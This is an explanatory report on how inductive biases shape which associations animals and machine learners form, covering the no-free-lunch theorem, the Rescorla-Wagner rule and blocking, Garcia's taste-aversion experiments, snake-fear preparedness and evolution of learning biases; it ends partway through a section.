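# How inductive biases limit which associations animals and AI systems learn

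## What an association is and why every learner needs a bias

Animals and many AI systems learn associations, which are learned links between a cue and the outcome it predicts. A cue is anything the learner can detect. An outcome is the event that drives the learning, such as food, illness, a reward signal or the correct label in a training set. An action can take the place of the cue, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Every learner forms some links more easily than others because of its senses, its starting state and the way it updates. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits its experience equally well.

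The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a theory of association in animals in 1898 (Pearce and Bouton, 2001, *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*). Ivan Pavlov's experiments, in which dogs salivated at a signal that regularly came before food, gave the field its standard procedure. Computer scientists came to the question of bias later, around 1980, through logic. A learning rule that two psychologists published in 1972 connects the two lines of work.

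The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a barista who gets a $1 tip from customer A on every visit and a $1 tip from customer B on every visit. One day the two come in together, and the barista expects $2 but finds $1. The sight of each customer is a cue, and the tip is the outcome. The prediction error is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, here −$1. The barista should now expect less, but it is unclear from whom, since B may have left nothing or the two may now split a tip. Credit assignment is the process that determines which earlier cues, actions or internal weights change after an outcome. Animals in the equivalent experiment lower their expectation for both cues. They are first trained with each cue separately, then given extra rewarded trials with the two together. Afterward they respond less to either cue alone, even though they have received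 more rewards in total.

### What the data leave open

The single dollar in the jar fits several hypotheses about A and B. More visits would help narrow them down, but one kind of ambiguity remains no matter how much data there is.

Suppose the barista notes whether each customer is a regular, whether it is morning, and whether it is raining. These three yes-or-no facts give eight kinds of visit. The barista has seen six of them, all but the two on rainy afternoons, and in all six the regulars tipped and the newcomers did not. A rule assigns "tip" or "no tip" to each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, four of which match every observation so far.

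| Rule | Regular, rainy afternoon | Newcomer, rainy afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Regulars tip | tip | no tip |
| Regulars tip, except on rainy afternoons | no tip | no tip |
| Regulars tip, and on rainy afternoons everyone does | tip | tip |
| Regulars tip, but on rainy afternoons only newcomers do | no tip | tip |

The six observations don't support the top row over the others, though most people would bet on it without hesitating. On each unseen kind of visit, two of the surviving rules predict a tip and two predict none.

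Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that any learner needs some preference that does not come from the data in order to generalize. A learner without one keeps every rule consistent with its experience and has no grounds for choosing among them. For any case it has not seen, each of these rules can be paired with another that differs only on that case, so half the rules predict one answer and half predict the other. The learner can therefore recall cases it has seen but cannot predict new ones. More experience does not help with the cases that remain unseen. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe each case, there are 1,048,576 possible cases, and after the learner has seen a million different ones, the rules still split evenly on each of the other 48,576.

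David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem quantifies this. Whatever the barista guesses for the two unseen kinds of visit, one of the four rules makes both guesses right, two make one right and one makes neither right, so the average is one out of two. The same holds for every learner and every size of problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the result as an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples over all yes-or-no classification problems. Wolpert's original paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applies the theorem to cross-validation, which picks whichever method predicts held-out data best. Loosely speaking, a researcher who instead picks the method that predicts worst will do better than cross-validation on as many possible problems as they do worse.

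The 50% figure depends on giving every rule equal weight, but real problems are not distributed that way. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a dataset whose labels follow a pattern has a short description, while labels drawn evenly from all possibilities almost never do (at most one string of bits in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more). Real datasets can be compressed a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues also reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, and the networks still generalized. A broad preference for simple rules seems to work on many unrelated problems, so the theorem gives no reason to think that each task needs its own hand-built learner.

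*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) had already identified a limit to that kind of answer. It explains that the even weighting is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world, and that observing that the real world is uneven does not favour any particular method. A learner's success depends on how well its preferences match the problems it meets. The two positions are more similar than they seem, and neither explains how a learner chooses between associations that are equally simple and fit the data equally well. Suppose every regular comes in the morning and every newcomer in the afternoon. "Regulars tip" and "morning customers tip" are then equally simple and equally accurate, so a preference for simplicity cannot decide between them, and the choice depends on some more specific feature of the learner.

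### Hard and soft biases

A hard bias makes an association impossible to represent or learn. For example, a barista who never looks outside cannot form any rule about rain. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) described this problem for early learning programs. If a program has a fixed language for stating concepts, and that language cannot express the right concept, the program cannot learn it from any number of examples.

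A soft bias only makes an association slower or less likely to form. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an example from curve fitting. A hard bias might limit a model to curves no more complicated than a parabola, while a soft bias might allow terms up to the fifteenth power but penalize higher powers more. When the points lie on a straight line, the penalized model fits the line, because the many wigglier curves that also pass through the points have larger penalties. It still fits a complicated curve when the points need one. In Wilson's comparisons, the penalized model did as well as or better than both the parabola and an unpenalized fifteenth-power model at every amount of data.

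Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. This is persuasive advice for predicting accurately, but less so for preventing a particular association from ever forming, because enough contrary evidence overrides a soft bias. That is useful when the bias is wrong, but it also means that misleading evidence can teach the learner the unwanted association.

Soft biases can still determine which rule a learner acquires, and they can come from unexpected sources, such as the training objective. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss networks that learn to turn English statements into questions. On simple sentences, "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front" give identical results, but the first rule fails on sentences with an embedded clause. Some networks learned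 the first rule, while networks trained on the same dataset with a different objective learned the second.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard account of how associations gain strength in 1972. Each cue $i$ has an associative strength $V_i$, the amount it contributes to the prediction of the outcome. After a trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

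$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the most strength the outcome can support, or zero when no outcome comes. The sum runs over all the cues present, so the bracketed term is the prediction error. The value of $\beta$ depends on the outcome, and $\alpha_i$ is the cue's salience, the rate at which it gains strength. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) note in *PALMS*, which presents their software version of the rule, that the physical intensity of the stimulus permanently fixes $\alpha_i$ in the original model. Pearce and Bouton call the sum by far the most important feature. Earlier rules compared $\lambda$ with the cue's own strength, so each cue gained strength as if it were alone.

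According to *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff described the same rule before the psychologists did, as a way to train simple networks. The rule can be derived in a few lines from gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern neural networks, which adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error.

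Let cue $i$ reach the learner as a number $x_i$, its scale, and give it an adjustable weight $w_i$. The prediction is $\sum_j w_j x_j$. Take half the squared error as the quantity to reduce:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lambda - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2.$$

Its slope with respect to $w_i$ is $-x_i(\lambda - \sum_j w_j x_j)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,x_i\Big(\lambda - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big).$$

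The cue's contribution to the prediction is $V_i = w_i x_i$. Multiplying both sides by $x_i$ gives

$$\Delta V_i = \eta\,x_i^2\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big),$$

which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha_i = \eta x_i^2$. Salience equals the learning rate times the squared scale of the cue. The square appears because scale counts twice: a large cue causes a larger change in its weight, and then multiplies that weight again when it next appears.

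Suppose a strong cue with scale 3 and a weak cue with scale 1 always occur together before the outcome. The learning rate is 0.05, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. Each cue's salience is the learning rate times the square of its scale, which is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 for the strong cue and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the weak one.

| After joint trial | Error on that trial | Strong cue | Weak cue |
|---|---|---|---|
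| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7875 | 0.0875 |
| in the limit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Learning has turned a threefold difference in the cues' scale into a ninefold difference in their strength, which the data did not require. Any pair of weights with $3w_1 + w_2 = 1$ predicts the outcome perfectly, including the pair that ignores the strong cue. Gradient descent from zero stops at $w_1 = 0.3$, $w_2 = 0.1$, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The barista example had the same problem, but with four possible rules instead of infinitely many possible weights.

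The weak cue would eventually have reached a strength of 1 if trained alone, but it stops at 0.1 when trained with the other cue. This effect is called overshadowing. Pavlov knew from experiments that when two stimuli together precede an outcome, often only one of them becomes a signal for it.

### Blocking

The shared error has a more surprising consequence when an animal has already learned about one of the cues. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Leon Kamin in which rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. Kamin then added a light to the noise, and the shock followed as before. The light was now as reliable a signal as the noise, yet when it later came on alone, the rats showed little or no fear. Blocking is this failure to learn about a cue because another cue presented with it already predicts the outcome.

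If the strong cue in the running example is trained alone until its strength is 1 and the weak cue is then added, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the weak cue gains nothing on any trial. A shorter head start causes partial blocking. After three trials alone, the strong cue has a strength of 1 − 0.55³, or about 0.83. That leaves an error of 0.17 for the two cues to share, and the weak cue ends up near 0.017 instead of 0.1. This 83% loss matches the strength the strong cue had already acquired, which agrees with the exact formula Qiao (2025) derives in *Attention as Conditioning*. The degree of blocking is 1 − (1 − rate)ⁿ, where n is the number of trials with the strong cue alone, however many joint trials follow.

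Blocking also works in the other direction, because a learner's existing expectations can outweigh a cue's salience. If the weak cue is trained to an associative strength of 1 beforehand, it completely blocks learning about the strong cue, even though the strong cue is nine times as salient.

All this depends on the error term. If we replace the bracket with $\lambda$ alone, cues gain strength whenever they coincide with the outcome, and blocking disappears. Qiao shows that two designs for a language model's short-term memory differ in the same way, and that one of them updates by exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

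The rule is a baseline, and animals depart from it in ways that bear on bias. If a tone sounds many times with no consequence, animals are later slow to learn that it predicts food. The rule cannot explain this, because no outcome was predicted and none occurred, so the error was zero throughout. The order of training also matters less than the rule implies. When two cues are trained together and then one is trained alone, responding to the absent cue falls, though the rule changes only cues that are present. Many theorists therefore let salience vary with experience, but they disagree about the direction. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that attention goes to cues that have predicted well, while John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that it goes to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. Experiments support each view, and Pearce and Bouton judge that blocking itself probably has more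 than one cause. A more serious limitation for this report is that each cue has a single salience $\alpha_i$, which cannot be high for one outcome and low for another. Rats' readiness to link illness with a taste, but not with a light, seems to require such a difference.

### Where a bias can enter

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, list many ways to build a preference into a neural network, including through its architecture, optimization method and earlier training. They add that designers sometimes do this unintentionally. The two-cue learner is small enough to show the effect of each method.

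The most drastic bias limits what the learner can represent. If the weak cue's scale is zero, its salience is also zero, and no number of trials will teach it, which makes this a hard bias. The starting weights can be nearly as effective. A learner that starts with the weak cue at strength 1 behaves as if it has already had the training, and in these joint trials the strong cue never gains any strength. Separate learning rates have a milder effect. Multiplying the weak cue's rate by nine makes the two cues share the prediction equally, at 0.5 each.

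The reward function is the fixed rule that turns events into reward or punishment during learning, and here it supplies $\lambda$. If it scores an event at zero, a learner that starts from zero forms no association with that event, even if the event matters to the animal or the designer. The reward function differs from the value function, which is the learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. In the example, the value function is the sum of the strengths. The usual extension for delayed rewards is temporal-difference learning, which adds the estimated value of the next situation to the current reward, so a cue can gain strength by leading to another cue that the learner already values.

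Limits on when updates happen are another, less obvious bias. With enough separate training, the strong and weak cues both reach a strength of 1. If learning stops after three trials, the strong cue has reached 0.83 and the weak one 0.14.

Training data can also change which association a learner forms. Goyal and Bengio call built-in structure "training data in disguise", and data can likewise substitute for structure. A designer can make a network recognize an object wherever it sits in an image by building that into the network or by training it on shifted copies. In the two-cue example, if each joint trial alternates with one in which the strong cue appears alone and no outcome follows, the only weights that fit every trial give the strong cue no weight. After 100 such pairs of trials, the strong cue's strength is about 0.01 and the weak cue's is about 0.96, a slow reversal of the original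 nine-to-one split. The same manipulation affects animals. *Classical Conditioning* (Eelen, 2018) describes three groups that all received stimuli A and B together, followed by shock, equally often. One group also received B alone without shock, another received B alone with shock, and the third had only the joint trials. Responding to A was strongest in the group that received B alone without shock and weakest in the group that received B alone with shock.

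## Pairings that animals and people learn easily or hardly at all

Until the 1960s, most psychologists assumed that an animal could link any cue to any outcome about equally well, an assumption called equipotentiality. A Macmillan textbook quotes Gregory Kimble making this claim in 1956 for "any stimulus that the organism can perceive". Equipotentiality allows some cues to be more salient than others, but a salient cue should be easy to link to any outcome.

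John Garcia came across contrary evidence in the early 1950s while studying the effects of radiation on rats for the US Navy. According to *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (American Scientist, 2015), the rats drank from plastic bottles before radiation made them sick. Afterward they refused the plastic bottles but still drank from glass ones. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste, so he tried sweet saccharin water. After a single pairing with radiation, the rats avoided saccharin for more than a month, but they seldom avoided the compartment where they had been irradiated.

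### The bright-noisy-water experiment

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) tested whether the type of outcome determines which cue a rat learns about. Thirsty rats licked at a spout. Each lick delivered flavoured water and set off a flashing light and a noise, so the rats encountered all the cues in the same way, by licking.

As Eelen describes it, one group received X-rays while drinking, a second drank flavoured water containing lithium chloride, a toxic salt that rats cannot tell from a harmless one, and a third got an electric shock two seconds after drinking. Training took several days, and between training days the rats drank plain water without the light or noise. The experimenters then tested the cues separately by offering either the flavoured water alone or plain water with the light and noise, and measured how much the rats drank.

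| Outcome in training | Flavour alone | Plain water with light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | drank much less | little or no avoidance |
| Shock | little or no avoidance | drank much less |

Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought it used too many treatments and others too few, while one objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets, using size and taste as the two cues. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid a certain taste.

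### Why salience cannot explain the result

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue $i$ gains strength at a rate $\alpha_i\beta_j$, its salience times a value set by the outcome $j$. Let $T$ be the taste and $L$ the light and noise. Both start at zero and always occur together, so they share the same prediction error on every trial, and the ratio of their gains is

$$\frac{\Delta V_T}{\Delta V_L}=\frac{\alpha_T\,\beta_j}{\alpha_L\,\beta_j}=\frac{\alpha_T}{\alpha_L}.$$

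The outcome multiplies both cues' gains by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. If the taste gains nine times as much strength as the light when illness follows, it must also gain nine times as much when shock follows. A stronger shock speeds up learning about both cues but doesn't change which one gains more. If each cue is trained separately, the ratio varies from trial to trial, but the more salient cue is still stronger after any equal number of trials.

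The same argument works for any rates $r_{ij}$, one for each cue and outcome. The rats' behaviour requires $r_{T,\text{ill}} > r_{L,\text{ill}}$ and $r_{L,\text{shock}} > r_{T,\text{shock}}$. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

$$r_{T,\text{ill}}\;r_{L,\text{shock}} \;>\; r_{L,\text{ill}}\;r_{T,\text{shock}}.$$

If every rate has the form $\alpha_i\beta_j$, both sides equal $\alpha_T\alpha_L\beta_{\text{ill}}\beta_{\text{shock}}$, so one cannot exceed the other. The simplest repair is to let each pair have its own rate and to track a separate strength for each outcome:

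$$\Delta V_{ij} = r_{ij}\Big(\lambda_j-\sum_k V_{kj}\Big).$$

Suppose the learning rates for illness are 0.45 for taste and 0.05 for light, and the rates for shock are the reverse. When taste and light are trained together, their final strengths are 0.9 and 0.1 for illness, and 0.1 and 0.9 for shock. The new rule needs a separate number for each pairing of cue and outcome, so a learner with 100 cues and 10 outcomes needs 1,000 numbers, compared with 110 under the original rule.

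As an alternative to a pair-specific learning rate, an animal may arrive with some pairs already associated, as Rescorla suggested in 1988, so that their strength starts above zero. Rats are somewhat reluctant to drink anything with a new flavour, even before it has made them ill, so an experiment has to distinguish this reluctance from learning.

### Biased attention and earlier experience

The 1966 experiment could not make that distinction because it had no control groups. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes the most serious alternative explanation, which Rescorla and Peter Holland raised in 1976. Illness might make a rat temporarily wary of all tastes, and shock might make it wary of all lights and noises. This selective attention could explain the results even if the rats' associations were not selective.

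Domjan and Van Miller found that rats avoided unfamiliar lights and noises, but not tastes, just after receiving a shock. Rats that received lithium 35 minutes before the test avoided an unfamiliar taste but not lights or noises. This wariness was brief and did not appear when the shock came five minutes before the test or the lithium six hours before.

They then designed an experiment whose results such wariness could not explain. Rats licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. Some then received lithium, some a shock and some a harmless injection. The next day, the rats that had received lithium got a shock and vice versa, so both groups had experienced both outcomes and differed only in which one had been paired with the cue. After the rats had spent three more days getting used to the chamber, the experimenters tested them with their original cue.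 A single trial was enough to make rats almost completely stop drinking when the cue was a light that had preceded shock or a taste that had preceded illness. The other two pairings produced no sign of learning.

This is much better evidence than the famous original study. Miller later showed that the effect does not depend on measuring drinking. A noise that had preceded shock made rats freeze, while a taste that had preceded illness made them gape and wipe their chins. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies with the full design of two cues and two outcomes, against about 3,000 published reports of taste aversion. A study that tests only taste and illness cannot show whether animals learn the association because the two are especially easy to link, or because the taste is salient or the illness is a powerful outcome.

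The full design is also symmetrical, so the finding is as much about lights and shock as about taste and illness, although people usually describe it only in terms of the latter. Other experimenters have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock under rather different conditions, so the bias against that pairing can be overcome.

Adult rats might have learned the bias from experience, since their meals have always paired tastes with sensations from the gut, while sights and sounds have gone with events outside the body. To test this, Domjan and colleagues used five-day-old pups. Because the pups' eyes and ears had not yet opened, the external cue was a cardboard floor instead of light and noise. Illness made the pups swallow less saccharin but did not make them avoid cardboard, while shock made them avoid cardboard but did not reduce how much saccharin they swallowed. One-day-old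 pups gave similar results. Experience in the womb could still explain the bias, though Domjan considers a strong genetic basis more plausible.

### Learning across hours

Illness from food usually begins long after the meal, but rats can learn to connect the two despite the delay. American Scientist reports that Garcia's rats developed an aversion to saccharin they had drunk 75 minutes before a drug made them ill. At the time, most researchers expected delays of more than a few seconds to prevent learning. Eelen cites an experiment with a delay of 24 hours, and Domjan writes that no other situation has produced learning across delays of four to six hours.

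Experiments ruled out the simple explanation that the taste lingers in the mouth until the illness starts. The psychologist Sam Revusky proposed that long delays normally prevent learning because other cues occur in the meantime and compete for the association. If illness becomes linked mainly to tastes, the sights and sounds of the intervening hours do not compete. Learning across long delays would then be a consequence of the pair-specific bias. The day-old pups are a difficulty for this theory because they already had the selective bias but could not bridge a delay. They learned to avoid saccharin when lithium followed at once, but not when it followed 30 minutes later. Domjan and colleagues found that the ability to bridge a delay develops on about the same schedule as other forms of working memory.

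People also associate illness more readily with new foods than with familiar ones. Children undergoing chemotherapy often come to dislike foods they ate around the time of treatment. Ilene Bernstein gave some children an unusual ice cream just before a session, and they later ate less of it than children who had no chemotherapy or who had it without eating the ice cream first. Bernstein then found that when children ate a novel food before treatment, the drugs had less effect on their liking for their normal diet, because they developed an aversion to the new food instead.

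### Do ordinary laws of learning explain taste aversion?

Eelen argues that rats learn taste aversions by the same laws as other associations, only with unusual parameters. Familiar flavours are slow to become aversive, just as familiar tones are slow to become signals for food. Random pairings of flavour and illness have no effect, and rats learn to prefer a flavour that reliably signals that illness will not follow. A flavour already associated with illness can also block learning about a second flavour presented with it.

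Eelen's strongest evidence is an experiment in which rats first learned that a black cage predicted nausea. When the experimenters added saccharin, the rats did not learn to avoid its taste. Eelen finds it implausible that an artificial association could so easily block one that evolution had prepared the animal to learn.

The experiment shows that an external cue can become a signal for illness if it is novel and salient enough. It is weaker evidence against a pair-specific rate. The revised rule keeps the shared prediction error, so if the cage already fully predicts the illness, saccharin gains no associative strength, however high its rate is. Blocking therefore provides evidence about the error term but very little about $r_{ij}$. The ordinary laws and the pair-specific rate are compatible, and the evidence supports both.

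The psychologist Thomas Testa proposed that learning rates differ because animals readily connect events that resemble each other or share a pattern in space and time. Tastes and nausea both occur inside the body, while lights and shocks come from outside it. A general preference for similar events could therefore produce the crossed result without a specific bias about poison. The experiments with pups do not rule this out, because a newborn might have the general preference too.

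### How a mouse brain links a flavour to later illness

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied what happens in the brain during the delay. Mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was either new to them or familiar from the four previous days. Half an hour later, an injection of lithium chloride made them ill. Two days later, the mice for which the flavour had been new strongly avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

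Brain-wide maps of activity pointed to a network in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, that responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one at every stage, from drinking through illness to the later test. This network might connect flavour and illness in three ways. The cells that responded to the flavour might stay active until the illness began, the illness might reactivate them, or it might activate different cells that joined the memory afterwards.

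The team recorded from individual cells in the central amygdala throughout the experiment. While the mice drank, 34% of the cells became more active in response to the new flavour, compared with 11% for water. In a separate experiment, the figure for a familiar flavour was 17%. Almost all the cells became quieter once drinking stopped, which rules out continuous activity as the link between the flavour and the later illness. The illness selectively reactivated the cells that had responded to the new flavour.

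The signal comes from a group of hindbrain cells that respond to malaise. Stimulating them with light half an hour after a mouse drank a new flavour created an aversion without lithium. Destroying them impaired learning and abolished the selective reactivation. The flavour cells that received the strongest input from the malaise cells responded more strongly when the mouse tasted the flavour again days later. If no illness followed, the amygdala's response to the flavour weakened as the mouse got used to it.

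Something must temporarily mark the flavour cells during the half hour between drinking and illness. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a mark an eligibility trace. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours, but not familiar ones, strongly increased the activity of an enzyme called PKA in the central amygdala, and suggest that this makes the cells more responsive to a later malaise signal. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) identified a second candidate in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*. Hindbrain cells release the chemical acetylcholine into the central amygdala both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. Reducing this signal impaired learning.

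These results suggest a possible physical basis for a pair-specific rate. The malaise signal reaches a place where recent flavours have left a trace, so learning depends on the cue and the outcome together. Zimmerman and colleagues describe this as a built-in prior working alongside a circuit for detecting novelty. But they did not test lights or shocks, so their experiments explain the long delay and the effect of novelty better than the crossed result of 1966. It is also unknown how well the mechanism separates two new flavours from the same meal.

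### Seligman's classes and the Brelands' animals

Not every species learns taste aversions. Greggor, Thornton and Clayton (2016), in *Harnessing learning biases is essential for applying social learning in conservation*, contrast rats, which scavenge many kinds of food, with vampire bats, which eat only blood and do not show taste aversion learning. A vampire bat that learned to avoid blood would have nothing else to eat.

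In *On the Generality of the Laws of Learning* (1970), Martin Seligman proposed ranking pairings by how much experience an animal needs before it reliably shows that it has learned them. An animal learns a prepared pairing after one or a few trials, as rats do with taste and illness. An unprepared pairing takes many trials, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. A contraprepared pairing takes a great many trials, or the animal never learns it. These classes are regions on a continuum from a strong soft bias in favour of a pairing to a nearly hard bias against it.

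The scheme describes how quickly animals learn pairings but does not explain why. Calling a pairing prepared adds nothing if the only evidence for it is that animals learn the pairing quickly. But *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* reports two further predictions of Seligman's theory, that prepared associations fade more slowly and that they resist what a person knows or is told about them. Seligman himself once fell ill with flu after eating filet mignon with béarnaise sauce. He could not bear the sauce from then on, even though he knew that flu had made him ill, but he developed no aversion to the filet.

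Animals can also find it hard to associate an action with its outcome. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961), former students of B. F. Skinner, described animals they had trained with food rewards for commercial displays. Raccoons learned to pick up coins and drop them into a bank, but later began to hold on to the coins and rub them together, even though this delayed their food. More than half the chickens trained to stand on a platform started scratching at it instead, and the Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" act.

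The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) interpret it as one kind of learning interfering with another. The trainer specifies which action earns food, but the animal also learns that the coin regularly comes before food. It then begins to treat the coin as it would treat food, rubbing it even though the reward schedule never favoured rubbing, and this disrupts the action that earns the reward. More training makes the problem worse because it strengthens the link between coin and food.

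### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Fear of snakes is the best-known proposed case of prepared learning in primates. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* summarizes a 1980 experiment by Mineka, Keir and Price with 10 wild-reared and 10 laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys. The monkeys had to reach past a real, toy or model snake to get food. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of all three, while most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only mildly. Rhesus monkeys therefore seem to acquire most of this fear through experience.

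Mineka and Cook found that monkeys became significantly afraid of snakes after only one session of watching another monkey react fearfully to a snake. All the observers were distressed in the first session. In later sessions, only those that could see the snake remained afraid, so they had learned about the snake and were not just reacting to the other monkey's alarm.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys can learn to fear any object by watching another monkey react to it with fear. They edited videotapes of frightened monkeys so that the same kind of fearful behaviour appeared to be a reaction to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. Each group of observers watched one version over 12 sessions. The observers became afraid of the snake and the crocodile, but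 not of the flowers or the rabbit. They had grown up in a laboratory, so earlier encounters with snakes are unlikely to explain the result.

A more serious alternative explanation is salience. A toy snake may hold a monkey's attention better than a flower, in which case it should also be the better cue for food. Cook and Mineka tested this in a 1990 follow-up and found that monkeys learned to use videotaped snakes and flowers as signals for food at comparable rates. Snakes had a clear advantage only when the outcome was fear. A single level of salience for each cue cannot easily explain this difference, although it is not a full reversal like the one in Garcia's rats.

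### Are prepared fears harder to lose?

Humans notice snakes quickly. Bownds (2008), in *innate fear of snakes in young humans*, describes an experiment in which children aged three to five paid more attention to pictures of snakes than to pictures of caterpillars, flowers and frogs, whether or not they had seen snakes before. The evidence for spiders is less consistent. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions* cites an experiment in which 53% of participants detected and identified an unexpected spider, compared with 10% for a housefly, but it also cites one in which people found snakes faster than spiders when the task was harder. Faster detection could speed up learning about snakes without any bias toward linking them to harm, so attention experiments cannot establish whether people have such a bias.

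Conditioning experiments test the association more directly. Typically, participants see two pictures, and a mild shock follows only one of them. Electrodes on the skin measure sweating, a sign of arousal. The shocks then stop, and the experimenters record how long participants keep responding more strongly to the picture that was paired with the shock. If prepared fears resist extinction, this extra response should last longer for pictures of snakes and spiders than for neutral pictures.

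In 2018, Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 of these experiments, with 1,887 participants in total. Only 10 (31%) found greater resistance to extinction for snakes and spiders. They concluded that preparedness does not explain where specific phobias come from.

Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that counting significant results is a poor way to test for a small effect. Experiments with too few participants usually miss such an effect, so most results should be negative even if it is real. Del Giudice found that the significant p-values clustered near zero, as they should if there is a true effect but not if researchers had merely selected lucky results.

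Del Giudice's estimate of the effect is small, about 3.5% of the relevant variance. It drops to 1.2% without the studies from Arne Öhman's group, which had reported the first positive findings. Detecting an effect of 1.2% with 80% reliability would take 100 to 230 participants, depending on how closely each person's responses to the two pictures agree. The median experiment had 54 participants, which gives it a 27% to 54% chance of detecting an effect that size, so 10 positive results out of 32 are unsurprising.

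The reanalysis supports the effect, but Del Giudice accepts that it may be too weak to explain phobias. The prediction that prepared fears resist knowledge has fared worse. In *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning*, Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020) conditioned people to fear pictures of snakes, spiders and pointed guns in three experiments. Telling participants that no more shocks would come eliminated the conditioned response to all of them. Guns are far too recent for evolution to have prepared a fear of them, yet fear of snakes and spiders proved no more resistant to instruction. Seligman's aversion to béarnaise sauce seems to have been more persistent than these participants' fear of snakes, although a mild shock in a laboratory is a weak substitute for a snakebite.

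### Biases that people learn

People also expect certain things to go together because of what they have learned before. A preregistered experiment with 100 participants tested whether this knowledge helps when several causes operate at once. If A1 causes A2 and B1 causes B2, an observer who sees both causes occur together also sees A1 followed by B2 and B1 followed by A2. These spurious links are as frequent as the true ones as long as the causes always occur together.

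Participants assembled a "builder" robot from two parts to produce a target robot, and earned more the closer the result came to the target. Each part of the builder always produced the same part of the new robot. For half the participants, these links stayed within a category, so that a head produced a head and an antenna produced an antenna. For the other half, every link crossed categories. Participants completed 72 training trials, then 144 test trials without feedback.

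When the links stayed within categories, participants' choices relied more on the true links relative to the spurious ones. Their earnings also depended less on how often a particular robot had appeared, which suggests they had learned about the parts and not just familiar combinations. However, these participants did no better than the others on new combinations. In a computational model with an adjustable bias against spurious links, the two groups showed no difference in the average strength of that bias, though individuals with a stronger bias did use fewer spurious links.

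The task may have been too short and simple to reveal a benefit on new combinations. The researchers took the models fitted to 46 of the participants and ran them for 1,080 training trials. With two parts per robot, models with a weak bias earned at least as much as the others on familiar combinations but notably less on new ones. With four parts, they did poorly on both.

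## How evolution produces a learning bias

Prepared learning is usually explained by an animal's evolutionary history. For example, rats that linked illness with tastes would have eaten less poison and left more descendants. This is plausible, but such a history is easy to think up once one knows what an animal learns quickly. In a statement from the University of Missouri–St. Louis (2014), the biologist Aimee Dunlap called these explanations "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". A proper test requires setting the conditions first and then observing which bias evolves.

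### Why reliability matters

Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, propose that reliability determines which learning biases evolve. Reliability here means how often a pairing an animal has experienced still holds when the animal acts on it. Selection should favour learning from cues that have been reliable over many generations.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a fly has found a bitter chemical at one of two egg-laying sites, which differ in smell and colour. Later it must choose between similar sites, and eggs laid at the wrong one die. A fly that goes by smell chooses correctly with probability $r_s$, and one that goes by colour with probability $r_c$. A third fly gives both cues equal weight and picks at random when they disagree. If the cues err independently, it chooses correctly with probability

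$$r_s r_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r_s(1-r_c) + r_c(1-r_s)\big] = \frac{r_s + r_c}{2}.$$

| Reliable cues | Goes by smell | Goes by colour | Weighs both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell and colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smell only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Colour only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

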